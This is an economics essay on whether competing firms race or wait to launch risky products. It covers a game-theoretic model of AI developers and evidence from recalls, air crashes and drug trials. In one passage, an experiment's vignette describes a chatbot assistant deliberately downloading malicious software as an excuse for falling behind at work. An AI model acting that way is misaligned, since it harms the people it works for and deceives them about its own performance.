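- ρ is the risk correlation, the degree to which one product being unsafe makes it likelier that the other is too. At 0 the risks are unrelated, and at 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe.
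- k is the leader's share of the market in the second period if it launched alone and the other firm then joins it. It is more than half, which is the first-mover advantage.
- δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

In the first period, each firm either launches its product or holds it back for testing. An unsafe product always causes harm in the period it launches, and the firm then withdraws it. A safe product always passes its tests. In the second period, a firm that waited decides whether to launch, using its own test result and anything it has learned from its rival. If both firms sell at the same time, they split the profits or the losses.

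Choi and colleagues focus on products risky enough to lose money on average in a single period, so that (1 − λ) − λL is negative. If L is 1, λ must be above 50%. When the risk is lower, both firms launch immediately, which also maximizes their combined profit.

Each firm has two incentives to launch early. If its rival waits, the firm can establish a lead by launching, and the first incentive is the payoff from launching alone minus the payoff when both wait. If its rival launches, a firm that waits enters late with a smaller share, and the second incentive is the payoff when both launch minus the payoff from following. Choi and colleagues call this second incentive the fear of missing out.

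Both firms launch when both incentives are positive and wait when both are negative. If each firm wants to launch only when its rival does, they may both launch or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other. If each wants to launch only when its rival waits, one launches and the other follows.

### A worked example

Suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe (ρ = 1), the two periods matter equally (δ = 1) and an unsafe product costs as much as a safe one earns (L = 1). Each product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and tests detect 75% of unsafe products.

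A firm that launches alone earns 1 in the first period and k in the second if the product is safe, or loses 1 if it is unsafe. The probability that the product is safe is 0.4, so the firm's expected payoff is 0.4 × (1 + k) − 0.6. Its rival sees the result and enters only if the product is safe, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × (1 − k). If both launch in the first period, their combined expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2, or 0.10 each.

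If both wait, each relies on its own test. Safe products are worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to each firm. An unsafe product has a 25% chance of passing each firm's test, and each firm loses 0.131 on average from such launches, allowing for the chance that the other firm also launches and shares the loss. Waiting together is therefore worth 0.069 to each firm.

| First period | k = 0.6 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.8 |
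|---|---|---|---|
| Launching alone (V1) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Following a rival's launch (V2) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Both launching | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both waiting | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Outcome | Both wait | One launches | Both launch |

When k is 0.6, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and together earn 0.14. If one firm launched, their combined profit would rise to 0.20, but the firm that launched would get only 0.04 and its rival would get 0.16.

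When k is 0.8, the leader keeps most of the market even after its rival has learned from it, so launching is better for each firm whatever the other does. The risk and test quality haven't changed, so the different outcome is due only to the larger first-mover advantage.

Between these cases, both firms do better if one launches than if neither does, but each would rather be the follower. When k is 0.7, for example, the leader gets 0.08 and the follower gets 0.12. If the firms could choose their dates freely, as in the previous section, this would be a waiting game.

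### What happens as the risk rises

Choi and colleagues find three regimes as the chance that a product is unsafe rises above 50%. In the first, competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which both firms launch although their combined profit would be highest if neither did. At higher risk, competition can cause too little entry, with fewer firms launching than would maximise combined profit. At still higher risk, neither firm launches in the first period, and an agreement between them would not change that. The table shows where the boundaries fall when L and δ are both 1 and firms avoid a race whenever waiting together is also an equilibrium.

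| Chance that a product is unsafe | k = 0.6 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | Race to the bottom possible | Race to the bottom possible |
| 55% to 62% | Too little entry possible | Race to the bottom possible |
| 62% to 73% | Too little entry possible | Too little entry possible |
| Above 73% | No distortion | No distortion |

Whether a distortion occurs also depends on the tests and on how similar the products are. In the worked example, k = 0.8 is in the range where a race to the bottom is possible, but none occurs. The firms earn a total of 0.20 by launching together, more than the 0.14 from waiting, because the tests miss a quarter of unsafe products and a launch reveals whether a product is safe.

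Perfect tests would remove that reason for launching, but firms may still launch. Suppose that tests detect every unsafe product, the chance that a product is unsafe is 55% and k is 0.8. Each firm gets 0.225 if both wait and 0.175 if both launch. But if only one launches, it gets 0.26 and its rival gets 0.09, so both launch and end up with less than if they had both waited.

These comparisons count only the firms' profits. A product may harm the public by more than the firm has to pay, or benefit consumers by more than the firm earns, or both. In the worked example, society is better off if both firms wait than if both launch when the total harm from an unsafe product is more than about 1.2 times the total benefit of a safe one in one period. Entry that is "too little" for the firms' combined profit may therefore be the right amount for the public. With k = 0.8, both firms may launch because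 that maximises their combined profit, even when society would be better off if both waited.

### Why similar products strengthen both tendencies

Correlated risks make a race to the bottom more likely, though they affect waiting games differently. A head start is worth most if both products turn out to be safe, because the firms then have to share the market. If each product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, both are safe 16% of the time when their risks are unrelated and 40% of the time when their risks are identical. Securing a large market share early is therefore more valuable when the risks are similar.

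Similarity also makes a rival's launch more informative. Suppose a firm's product has passed a test that detects 75% of unsafe products, and then its rival's product fails in public. If the risks are unrelated (ρ = 0), the chance that the firm's own product is unsafe remains 27%. If ρ is 0.5, the chance rises to 50%, the point at which launching is no longer worthwhile. If ρ is 1, the firm knows that its product is unsafe. So in this example, learning from a rival's failure prevents a launch only when ρ is above 0.5. Firms that wait mainly to learn from each other therefore generally wait more when their products are alike.

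Choi and colleagues also found a reason to wait that does not involve learning. When the firms' risks are unrelated and moving first brings little advantage, a firm may hold back because its rival will probably fail and leave it the whole market. This assumes that the rival's failure does not turn customers against the survivor.

Choi and colleagues assume that AI risks are correlated because developers build many systems by adapting the same few general-purpose models. They do not estimate ρ or the model's other quantities for actual companies. Their model explains how firms could race or wait, but predicting which they will do requires evidence about the size of the first-mover advantage and the losses from failure.

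### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, everyone knows by the end of the first period whether a launched product is safe, but some harms take longer to appear. If half of unsafe products caused no visible harm in their first period, a first period without visible harm would reduce the chance that a product was unsafe only from 60% to 43%. A follower might then launch and repeat the leader's mistake. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) argue that economists have largely overlooked such delays. They model research races in which results arrive only after a lag.

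Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If the firm had to pay for the harm in both periods, launching alone in the worked example with k = 0.8 would be worth −0.48 instead of 0.12, and both firms would wait. If the firm did not have to pay for the continuing harm, its incentive to launch would not change, but the public would be worse off.

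Real firms also differ from each other, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, and a small difference can lead both to launch. In the worked example with k = 0.6, both firms wait, but if just one of them could keep 70% of the market after leading, it would launch and the other would follow. Differences do not always solve the problem, however. In *Who goes first?*, Wagner (2018) found that total investment remains too low when some firms are moderately better informed than others. In *Strategic investment evaluation*, Kirpalani and Madsen (2023) model two firms that gather information privately and invest publicly. The firms' combined payoff is highest in an equilibrium where they behave differently from each other, but there are other equilibria, so they may not reach that one.

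Each firm in the model keeps its test results to itself, which wastes a lot of useful information if the two products carry identical risks. In the worked example, an unsafe product has a 25% chance of passing one firm's tests but only about a 6% chance of passing both. Sharing results would raise the value of waiting together from 0.069 to 0.18 for each firm, making it better than launching together. Neither firm would then need a public launch to learn what the other's tests had already shown.

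Disclosure does not always have this effect. Choi and colleagues cite research by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti in which disclosure can make a race either better or worse. Firms may also have reasons for secrecy that the model leaves out. Hendricks and Porter suggest that oil companies failed to coordinate their drilling partly because coordination would have required them to reveal how they interpreted seismic data, and they could then have lost their advantage in future auctions.

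## What does a public failure cost, and who pays?

When a product fails in public, the firm that sold it may lose customers, face lawsuits or lose its licence to operate. Its share price may fall, and the government may tighten the rules for the whole industry. Most of these costs fall on any firm that fails, whether it launched first or fifth. A cost lowers V1 relative to V2 only if a firm can avoid it by waiting.

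### Which costs does waiting avoid?

Suppose the leader has a 20% chance of a public failure, in which it would lose 120. The follower learns from the leader's launch, so it has only a 10% chance of failure and would lose 100. The leader's expected loss is 24 and the follower's is 10, so the first-mover penalty is 14. The follower's lower chance of failure accounts for 10 of the penalty, and the leader's larger loss in a failure accounts for the other 4. The remaining 10 of the leader's expected loss is what a firm would expect to lose even if it launched second, so it gives either firm much less reason to wait.

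| Cost | Who pays | What a later firm might avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | Any firm that fails, and sometimes its rivals | Extra publicity for the first failure |
| Lawsuits | Any firm whose product causes harm | The cost of a test case |
| Loss of a licence | Usually only the firm that failed | Extra severity towards the first offender |
| Tighter rules | Every firm in the industry | Very little |
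| Lost market value | Shareholders of any firm that investors expect to suffer | Its share of the savings above |

Some of these costs may be higher for a later firm. Once one company's product has injured people, a second company can hardly argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the danger. New rules may also require a firm that has not launched yet to get an approval that the first firm never needed. But a regulator may punish only the firm that failed, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless-car permits in 2023.

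Lost market value mostly overlaps with the other costs of a failure. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a fall in the price already includes the losses they expect from lawsuits and departing customers. It can also reflect a lower opinion of the company's technology, as when Alphabet's shares fell after its Bard chatbot made a mistake in a demonstration. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) reviews several studies in which shareholders lost more than the direct cost of a recall. The researchers suspected that the difference was lost goodwill.

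The first firm to launch is also not always the first to fail. Suppose each product, once on sale, fails at a steady rate of 0.5 a year. A leader with a one-year head start would fail first about 70% of the time, but one with a one-month head start would do so only 52% of the time. If followers launch quickly, a penalty for the first failure therefore puts the leader at only a small disadvantage.

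### Does the first failure cost more?

Car recalls provide some evidence that a public failure costs a company more if it goes first. *Hiding in the Herd* examined 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013, according to the trade magazine FenderBender. Carmakers announced 73% of them in clusters, which lasted 34 days on average. The first recall in a cluster brought a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than later recalls did. If a later recall costs a company 100, the first costs up to 167, so at most about 40% of the first company's loss comes from having gone first.

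In an example from the study, quoted by the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, Ford announced a recall over leaky fuel tank valves on August 21, 2017, and Honda and Chrysler announced recalls of their own within days. The researchers suggest that carmakers respond to each other's recalls as well as to their own knowledge of defects. If so, companies may be waiting for a competitor to admit a fault first, while their customers go on driving faulty cars.

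The 67% has other possible explanations. The first recall in a cluster may tend to be more serious. Investors may also mark down every carmaker when the first recall appears, so part of a later company's loss would come before its own announcement. In any case, the study compares the order in which companies announced recalls, which may differ from the order in which they launched their cars.

### When rivals lose and when they gain

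A failure can harm rivals through contagion if customers, investors or regulators conclude that similar products are also unsafe. It can at the same time help rivals if the failed firm's customers switch to them.

After an air crash, passengers can choose another airline or fly less. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated these effects using the share prices of airlines that did not crash. They measured how far each price moved beyond what they would normally expect, and compared this with how much the airline's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. If passengers switch, airlines with more overlap should do better. If they fly less, share prices should fall regardless of overlap. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects.

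Whether a disaster hurts or helps rivals seems to depend on its size. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares fell after crashes with many deaths but rose after crashes with few. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers crashes from 1984 to 1997, found no sign that passengers switched to other large airlines after a large airline had a crash, but small airlines lost passengers.

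Even the airline that crashed often lost little. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after accidents with expected demand. They found little or no effect before the US deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs of one in later crashes. Shareholders lost money, but quite little compared with the crash's total cost to society. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs, which leaves lost demand as the main penalty. People may react more strongly when a new product fails, because it has no long record of safe use.

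Contagion was much stronger in the toy industry. In 2007, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most were for high levels of lead, and almost all of the recalled toys came from China, where other toy companies also had their products made. Freedman and colleagues studied monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, focusing on the last three months of each year. Shops had already removed the recalled toys, so the study measured the effect on toys still being sold.

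Companies with no recalls sold about 25% fewer toys at Christmas 2007 than in earlier years. Companies that had recalled one type of toy sold about another 30% fewer of that type, although this estimate is less certain. Their other types of toy sold better than toys from companies with no recalls.

Sales losses therefore depended more on the type of toy than on the company. After adjusting for sales at the start of each year, Mattel's sales fell by 18% despite its 12 recalls, while sales across the whole market fell by 25%. Mattel sold many types of toy, so parents who avoided one type could still buy another from the company. Tomy had no recalls, but its sales fell by more than the market average. It sold mainly preschool vehicles, the same category as the Thomas and Friends trains that RC2 had recalled. Freedman and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar pattern for cars.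 Demand fell for the recalled model and for cars of similar size from other companies, but not for the recalling company's other cars.

Freedman and colleagues could not determine how much of the fall in toy sales was due to the recalls. The whole market fell by about 13% without the adjustment for early sales. Some families may have bought other presents instead, and video game sales rose by about 43% that year. But book sales were flat, which suggests a weak economy was not the only cause. In a survey that October, a third of American adults said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls.

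The recalls also led to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which applied to companies whether or not they had recalled anything. A toy company that had let its rivals take the first risk would still have faced the new law and most of the fall in sales.

### Why firms share a reputation

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), Tirole explains why people judge members of a group by each other's conduct. In his model, a buyer chooses whether to give a supplier a valuable task or a less valuable one where cheating would do less harm. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the damage to their reputation. The buyer may not discover that a supplier has cheated before, so it also considers how suppliers in general behave.

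Firms share the damage from a public failure when customers know something about each firm but not enough to tell the careful ones from the careless. Most buyers of AI products are probably in this position, since they cannot inspect a model or repeat its safety tests. The group's reputation would not matter if buyers knew each supplier's full record, and no supplier would have a reason to protect that reputation if buyers knew nothing about individual records.

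Tirole also found that one bad period can do lasting damage. Suppliers who have cheated have less reputation left to protect, so they keep cheating. Newcomers then face undeserved suspicion, and if the old suppliers leave slowly enough, honesty isn't worthwhile for the newcomers either. Tirole was writing mainly about corruption, but the same reasoning suggests a risk in launching second, because customers may no longer trust any firm after careless rivals have gone first.

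Shared reputations can also improve quality. Fleckinger (2024) models a market where buyers can only sometimes verify producers' quality, and finds that pooling reputations can make the more efficient producers try harder. But such groups tend to break up unless some members compensate others. *Banks' Reputation Commons* argues that a shared reputation gives companies a reason to cooperate and protect it, and that self-regulation needs effective sanctions and the power to exclude members.

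### What contagion does to V1 and V2

In the earlier war of attrition, a first-mover penalty of 20 reduced V1 from 100 to 80, left V2 at 110 and raised the expected delay to 1.9 years. Suppose this penalty is a 20% chance of a failure that reduces the leader's payoff by 100. The table shows how the delay changes if the failure also affects the follower.

| Effect of the leader's failure on the follower | V1 | V2 | Expected delay |
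|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 50 from new customers | 80 | 120 | 2.5 years |
| No effect | 80 | 110 | 1.9 years |
| Loses 50 through contagion | 80 | 100 | 1.3 years |
| Loses 100 through contagion | 80 | 90 | 0.6 years |

When the follower loses as much as the leader from the leader's failure, waiting no longer protects the follower. Firms then delay launching as long as they would if every firm that launched faced the penalty.

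Contagion can also lower V1, because the follower's failure may hurt the leader. If the follower has a 5% chance of failing and the leader would lose 50 as a result, V1 falls from 80 to 77.5. With V2 at 100, the expected delay rises from 1.3 to about 1.5 years, still less than the 1.9 years without contagion. Contagion shortens the wait as long as it reduces V2 by a larger proportion than V1. It probably does if the leader, which launches knowing less, is more likely to fail than the follower.

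Contagion also gives each firm a stake in its rival's safety. If the follower would lose 50 when the leader fails, cutting the chance of that failure from 20% to 10% is worth 5 to the follower, so it could gain by sharing a test result or safety technique with the leader. If the follower would instead gain 50 from new customers, the same improvement would reduce its expected gain by 5. So the conditions that encourage firms to wait for each other can also discourage them from helping each other with safety.

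These figures assume that the follower would still launch after the leader failed. If the follower learns from the failure that its own product is also unsafe, it will not launch, so contagion takes away little that it would have earned. A follower loses the most to contagion when customers wrongly believe that its product shares the leader's fault.

### Do people blame all AI systems for one failure?

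Experiments suggest that people generalise from one AI system to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news article about a disabled woman whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was similar among people who worked or had trained in technology.

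The difference remained in another study, in which Longoni and colleagues told participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average. They did this in case people had simply expected algorithms to make more mistakes. Participants also thought that algorithms were more alike than people were, which statistically explained most of the effect. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the algorithms had little in common, or when a human oversaw the algorithm. A company might therefore limit contagion by convincing customers that its system works differently from a rival's.

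*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared misconduct with normal behaviour, which measures contagion more directly. In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the misconduct was an assistant deliberately downloading malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. Participants who read about a chatbot doing this rated chatbot assistants in general as more likely to act immorally (an average of 3.93 out of 7) than those who read about a chatbot behaving normally (2.74). Human assistants suffered a similar loss of reputation when the culprit was human.

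In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and every participant rated both AIs in general and humans in general. Misconduct by an AI Ezal raised the rating for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but the same misconduct by a human Ezal had no significant effect on the rating for humans. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as more alike than humans. Neither experiment tested whether participants would stop using a competing company's product, and the story was unusual.

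*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found in eight experiments that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had. This is compatible with contagion, because people can blame a company less for a failure and still expect other systems to fail. If both findings hold for AI products, the company that fails loses less and its rivals lose more, which narrows the gap between V1 and V2.

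This leniency may not extend to chatbots. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that the effect depended on whether the algorithm seemed human and whether its task was interactive. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people judge humanlike AI more harshly, that they blame companies more if they overstate what their AI can do, and that one failure reduces trust in other AI systems.

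No study appears to have tested whether people judge the first AI failure more harshly than later ones. In the experiments by Longoni and Manoli, each participant read about a single failure. A suitable experiment would describe the same two failures at two companies and vary which came first. People might judge the first failure more harshly because it is more shocking, or the second because that company had a warning.

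### Firms with little to lose

An established company can lose sales of its older products when a new one fails. A startup may have no older products, and limited liability normally caps its owners' losses at what they invested. If a company is judgment-proof, the economists' term for one whose assets cannot cover the harm it causes, the victims bear the rest.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and earns 50 if it causes none. A company that could pay for all the harm expects to earn 45 and lose 100, so it would not launch. If a failure would also destroy 500 worth of its other business, its expected result falls from −55 to −105. A startup with assets of 100 also expects to earn 45, but it can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is 10 and it gains 35 on average by launching. If the product causes harm, 900 of it goes uncompensated.

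A first-mover penalty may deter established companies and leave the first launch to a startup that cannot pay for any harm it causes. Established companies could still suffer if the damage from a failure spread to them, even though they had no control over the product. Compulsory insurance is one way to make the startup bear more of the risk.

Larger companies do not always lose more, though. Mattel did better than the overall toy market despite its recalls, and small airlines lost passengers when large ones crashed. Freedman and colleagues point out that many parents may not know that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys, which gives a company a reason to keep its name separate from its brands. An established company might similarly protect itself by launching a risky product under a new name, though it would lose some of the customers its own name would attract. The owners of a startup that investors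 value at billions can also lose that value in a failure, even if the company has little cash to pay its victims.

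## Do drug and device makers wait for a rival to go first?

Drug companies mostly race to win approval, but they also seem to slow their clinical trials when a rival's results are on the way. Medical device makers have a further reason to hold back, because the first device of its kind takes longer to get approved.

In both industries, firms also abandon products after a rival's failure. This doesn't by itself show that they were waiting, which would mean holding back before they knew the rival's result. They may have been racing until they learned of the failure.

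### What patents and trials do to the reward for being first

A company normally has to test a new drug in three phases of human trials before selling it in the US. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether the drug works, and phase 3 tries to confirm the result in a much larger group. Most drugs fail along the way. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, cites estimates that 32% of drugs entering phase 2 go on to phase 3 and 16% win approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

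A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. The average drug reaches the market with about 11 or 12 years of protection left (DiMasi and Paquette, 2004, *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*). Each year a company waits therefore uses up almost a tenth of its protected sales. In the earlier war-of-attrition model, a first-mover penalty of 20 delayed the first launch by 1.9 years. If both payoffs also shrank by 9% a year as patents ran down, the delay would be only about one year.

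The same problem affects devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device rules, notes that a longer assessment shortens a device's effective patent life, and that EU device makers, unlike drug makers, cannot get that time back.

A patent prevents rivals from selling the same molecule, but they can often develop a different one that acts on the same target in the body. They can learn from the leader's results whether the target is promising, but they still have to run their own trials because regulators require evidence for each new drug.

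### The race to be approved

DiMasi and Paquette studied 72 classes of drugs, each made up of drugs with the same main use and either similar chemistry or the same mechanism. When the first drug in a class won US approval in the 1970s, a median of 10.2 years passed before a second arrived. For classes that began between 1995 and 1998, the median was 1.2 years. The FDA approved the antibiotics Biaxin and Zithromax one day apart in 1991. Such short gaps are evidence against the criticism, often made of the drug industry, that the second and third drugs of a given type are copies of a successful original. If they were, many firms would be waiting for a pioneer to prove that a market exists.

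No company can develop a drug in a year, so the later firms must have started long before the first approval. DiMasi and Paquette found that the great majority of follow-on drugs in the newer classes were already in human trials by then. In *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, DiMasi and Faden (2011) examined five decades of patent filings and development histories and also concluded that these firms were racing, not imitating. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, partly funded that study and had an interest in the answer, but the approval dates are public and hard to explain in any other way.

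These studies provide weaker evidence about the early stages of development. A firm whose drug was in trials before a rival's approval could still have waited for the rival's phase 2 results before starting. The 2004 study also covers only classes in which a second drug reached the market, so it leaves out any in which potential followers waited and then gave up.

Drug makers gain less from launching first than the pace of their race suggests. Schulze and Ringel, of the Boston Consulting Group, studied drugs launched between 1990 and 2010 and found that therapeutic advantage mattered more for commercial success than order of entry. Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success* gives the example of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which was fifth to market, nine years after the first drug in its class, but reached double the peak annual sales of its competitors. McKinsey analysed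 492 launches between 1986 and 2012 and found only a weak average advantage to being first, which often vanished when the lead was short or the first company was small. It counted only drugs with annual sales above $100 million, so, like the early studies of pioneers in other markets, it left out pioneers that failed.

A firm that expects the best drug to win still has little reason to delay its trials. It can develop a better molecule while its rival develops the first one, and delay would use up part of its patent term.

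### The longer wait for a pioneering device

For medical devices, the approval process creates a first-mover penalty. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk device of a given type with how long it took for later ones. Approval took 34% (7.2 months) longer for pioneers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, found that the first entrant tends to be approved faster than later ones.

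The delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence the FDA would want, and had little to do with how novel the technology was. When the agency published formal guidance for nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The first company helps the regulator work out how to judge a product, which benefits its competitors.

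Stern also found that small firms were less likely than large ones to be pioneers. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect a startup to go first, but a startup may not be able to afford an extra seven months without sales. Who goes first therefore depends on the kind of penalty, because damage to reputation discourages established companies most, while a long approval process discourages small ones.

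Stern's results show that the penalty exists and suggest that it affects which firms pioneer. They do not show that any firm held back a finished device until a rival had applied. The penalty may be too small to matter if the first firm expects a long period alone in the market, although Stern (2013) noted that slower approval for pioneers also shortens that period.

### Dropping a drug after a rival fails

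A rival's failure is good news for a drug company because it removes a competitor, but bad news if the two drugs work the same way. Krieger measured which effect is stronger, using 10,639 phase 2 projects from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. The study compared how often companies dropped projects in the about six months after a rival's failure with how often they dropped similar projects when no rival had failed.

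| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate of dropping projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

When the failed drug had the same mechanism, then, the warning from its failure outweighed the benefit of losing a competitor. The benefit showed up only in diseases that few companies were working on, where firms were more likely to continue after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed. Companies in phase 3 did not react to phase 2 failures, presumably because they already had better evidence of their own.

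In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

These companies were already running expensive trials of their own when the news came, so they had not been waiting. Krieger assumes that firms do not delay trials to learn from competitors, because delay wastes patent time. The study found that leaders and followers responded to failures in much the same way, but it did not test whether some firms had started late on purpose.

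The 109% increase is also from a low base, and most projects continued. Companies dropped an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even after the most relevant kind of failure the figure would be about 2.5%.

The prospect of learning from a rival can even encourage a company to start sooner. Suppose a trial costs 60, with 20 due at the start and 40 later. A successful drug is worth 200 and the chance of success is 25%, so the trial is worth 50 − 60, or −10, and the company would not run it. Now suppose a rival testing a similar drug will report before the second payment is due. There is a 50% chance that the rival fails, in which case the company's own chance of success drops to 5% and it quits, having lost 20. Otherwise its chance of success rises to 45% and it expects to gain 90 − 60, or 30. Starting the trial is now worth 5 on average.

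If delay didn't reduce the drug's value, waiting for the rival's result before spending anything would be worth 15, and the company would do better to wait. But if waiting used up three of 12 years of patent protection and so reduced the drug's value to 150, waiting would be worth only 3.75, and the company would start at once and plan to quit if the rival failed. This fits Krieger's finding that companies took riskier projects into phase 2 when more rivals were testing the same mechanism. A company can commit to a clinical trial gradually, unlike a launch in the earlier waiting games.

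### Slowing down until a rival reports

To detect waiting, a researcher has to look at what companies do before a rival's result comes out. Two changes in US law provide a test, because they forced companies to reveal more about their trials, which made watching a competitor more worthwhile.

The first change came in 2007, when Congress required companies to publish detailed trial designs and results. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies then became 12.6% more likely to suspend a project and started 19.6% fewer new ones. The effect was larger for diseases where companies ran most of the trials than for those where academics did. Medical journals had already pushed academics to register their trials, so this difference supports the view that disclosure was responsible. The suspensions look like reactions to bad news. The drop in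 new projects is harder to interpret, because companies may have been waiting for rivals' data or may have learned enough to see that their ideas would fail.

Companies often ignored the 2007 law, and it did not cover drugs that never won approval. In 2017 the FDA closed that gap and tightened the deadlines. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found that the share of unsuccessful phase 2 trials with results published within two years rose from 60% to 75%. Over the same period, drug development slowed:

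- The median phase 2 trial took about 900 days, up from about 700.
- Fewer than half of phase 1 trials led to another trial of the same drug within a year, down from nearly 70%.
- Two years into a phase 2 cancer trial, companies were using fewer than four hospitals or other sites on average, down from about eight.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as rising costs, and Cunningham and colleagues call these patterns suggestive. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors also published far more results after 2017, but their trials slowed much less. And after the rule took effect, companies cut back most when many trials of related drugs had finished but their results had not yet been reported. Before 2017, the number of unreported trials made little difference. We would expect this pattern if companies were waiting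 for others' results, since they slowed down when results were coming but before they knew whether those results were good or bad.

Publication requirements may also contribute to the slowdown, because a company may delay a trial to keep rivals from learning from its results for free. This would still be a response to a first-mover penalty, although the company would be protecting its own knowledge rather than waiting for a rival's.

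Disclosure has the opposite effect here from the one in the earlier example of two AI firms, where sharing test results removed the need for either to launch first. Those firms had already run their tests. When firms know that the results of future tests will be made public, each has less reason to pay for one. Cunningham and colleagues show in a simple model that full disclosure can therefore be worse for the public than partial disclosure, if patients lose enough from the delay. But disclosure also has benefits. Hsu and colleagues found that reports of patients harmed by a drug fell by about 43% after the 2007 law.

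A pioneer may help its rivals most when its drug is very novel. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to later ones with similar molecules in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*. Novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs. A company that does not want to help its rivals could wait, but it could also work on something less original.

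### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disease that prevents the liver from clearing ammonia from the blood. Diet and medication kept it mostly under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers injected him with a cold virus (an adenovirus) modified to carry a working copy of the gene he lacked. He had a severe immune reaction, his organs failed, and he died four days after the injection.

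The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after a similar treatment. In January 2000 it halted all gene-therapy trials at the university's institute. James Wilson, who ran the institute, had also founded Genovo, a company with a financial interest in the institute's research. Gelsinger's family sued and settled. In 2005 the university and a hospital involved in the trial paid the government about $1 million to settle further claims.

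Two Schering-Plough cancer trials that also delivered adenoviruses to the liver stopped soon after the death. Other companies continued with adenoviruses but injected them directly into tumours. China approved a treatment of this kind from SiBiono in 2003. Introgen Therapeutics pursued a similar one in the US until 2008, when the FDA declined to review its application. Researchers working on inherited diseases, including Wilson, turned increasingly to adeno-associated viruses, which usually provoke a weaker immune response. European regulators approved the first such treatment in 2012, and the FDA approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017.

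Companies' behaviour after 1999 is better evidence that they learned from a failure than that they waited for someone else to take the next risk. Their response depended on how closely their treatment resembled the one that had killed Gelsinger. The most similar trials stopped, while other researchers changed the virus or the way they delivered it. Two other problems could also help explain the long gap that followed. Companies lacked a safe way to deliver the genes, and from 2002 children in a French gene-therapy trial that used a different virus developed leukaemia.

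### Torcetrapib and the drugs that followed

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL or "good" cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP. The main trial had enrolled about 15,000 patients, and Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug. On December 2 it stopped the trial because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer's shares fell about 11% on the next trading day.

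Roche and Merck were developing CETP drugs too. If they had been waiting for Pfizer's result, this was the time to pull out. Both continued, and Eli Lilly later joined them.

| Drug | Company | Main trial began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | Pfizer | 2004 | Stopped in 2006 after excess deaths |
| Dalcetrapib | Roche | 2008 | Stopped in 2012 for lack of benefit |
| Anacetrapib | Merck | 2011 | Modest benefit in 2017, but Merck did not seek approval |
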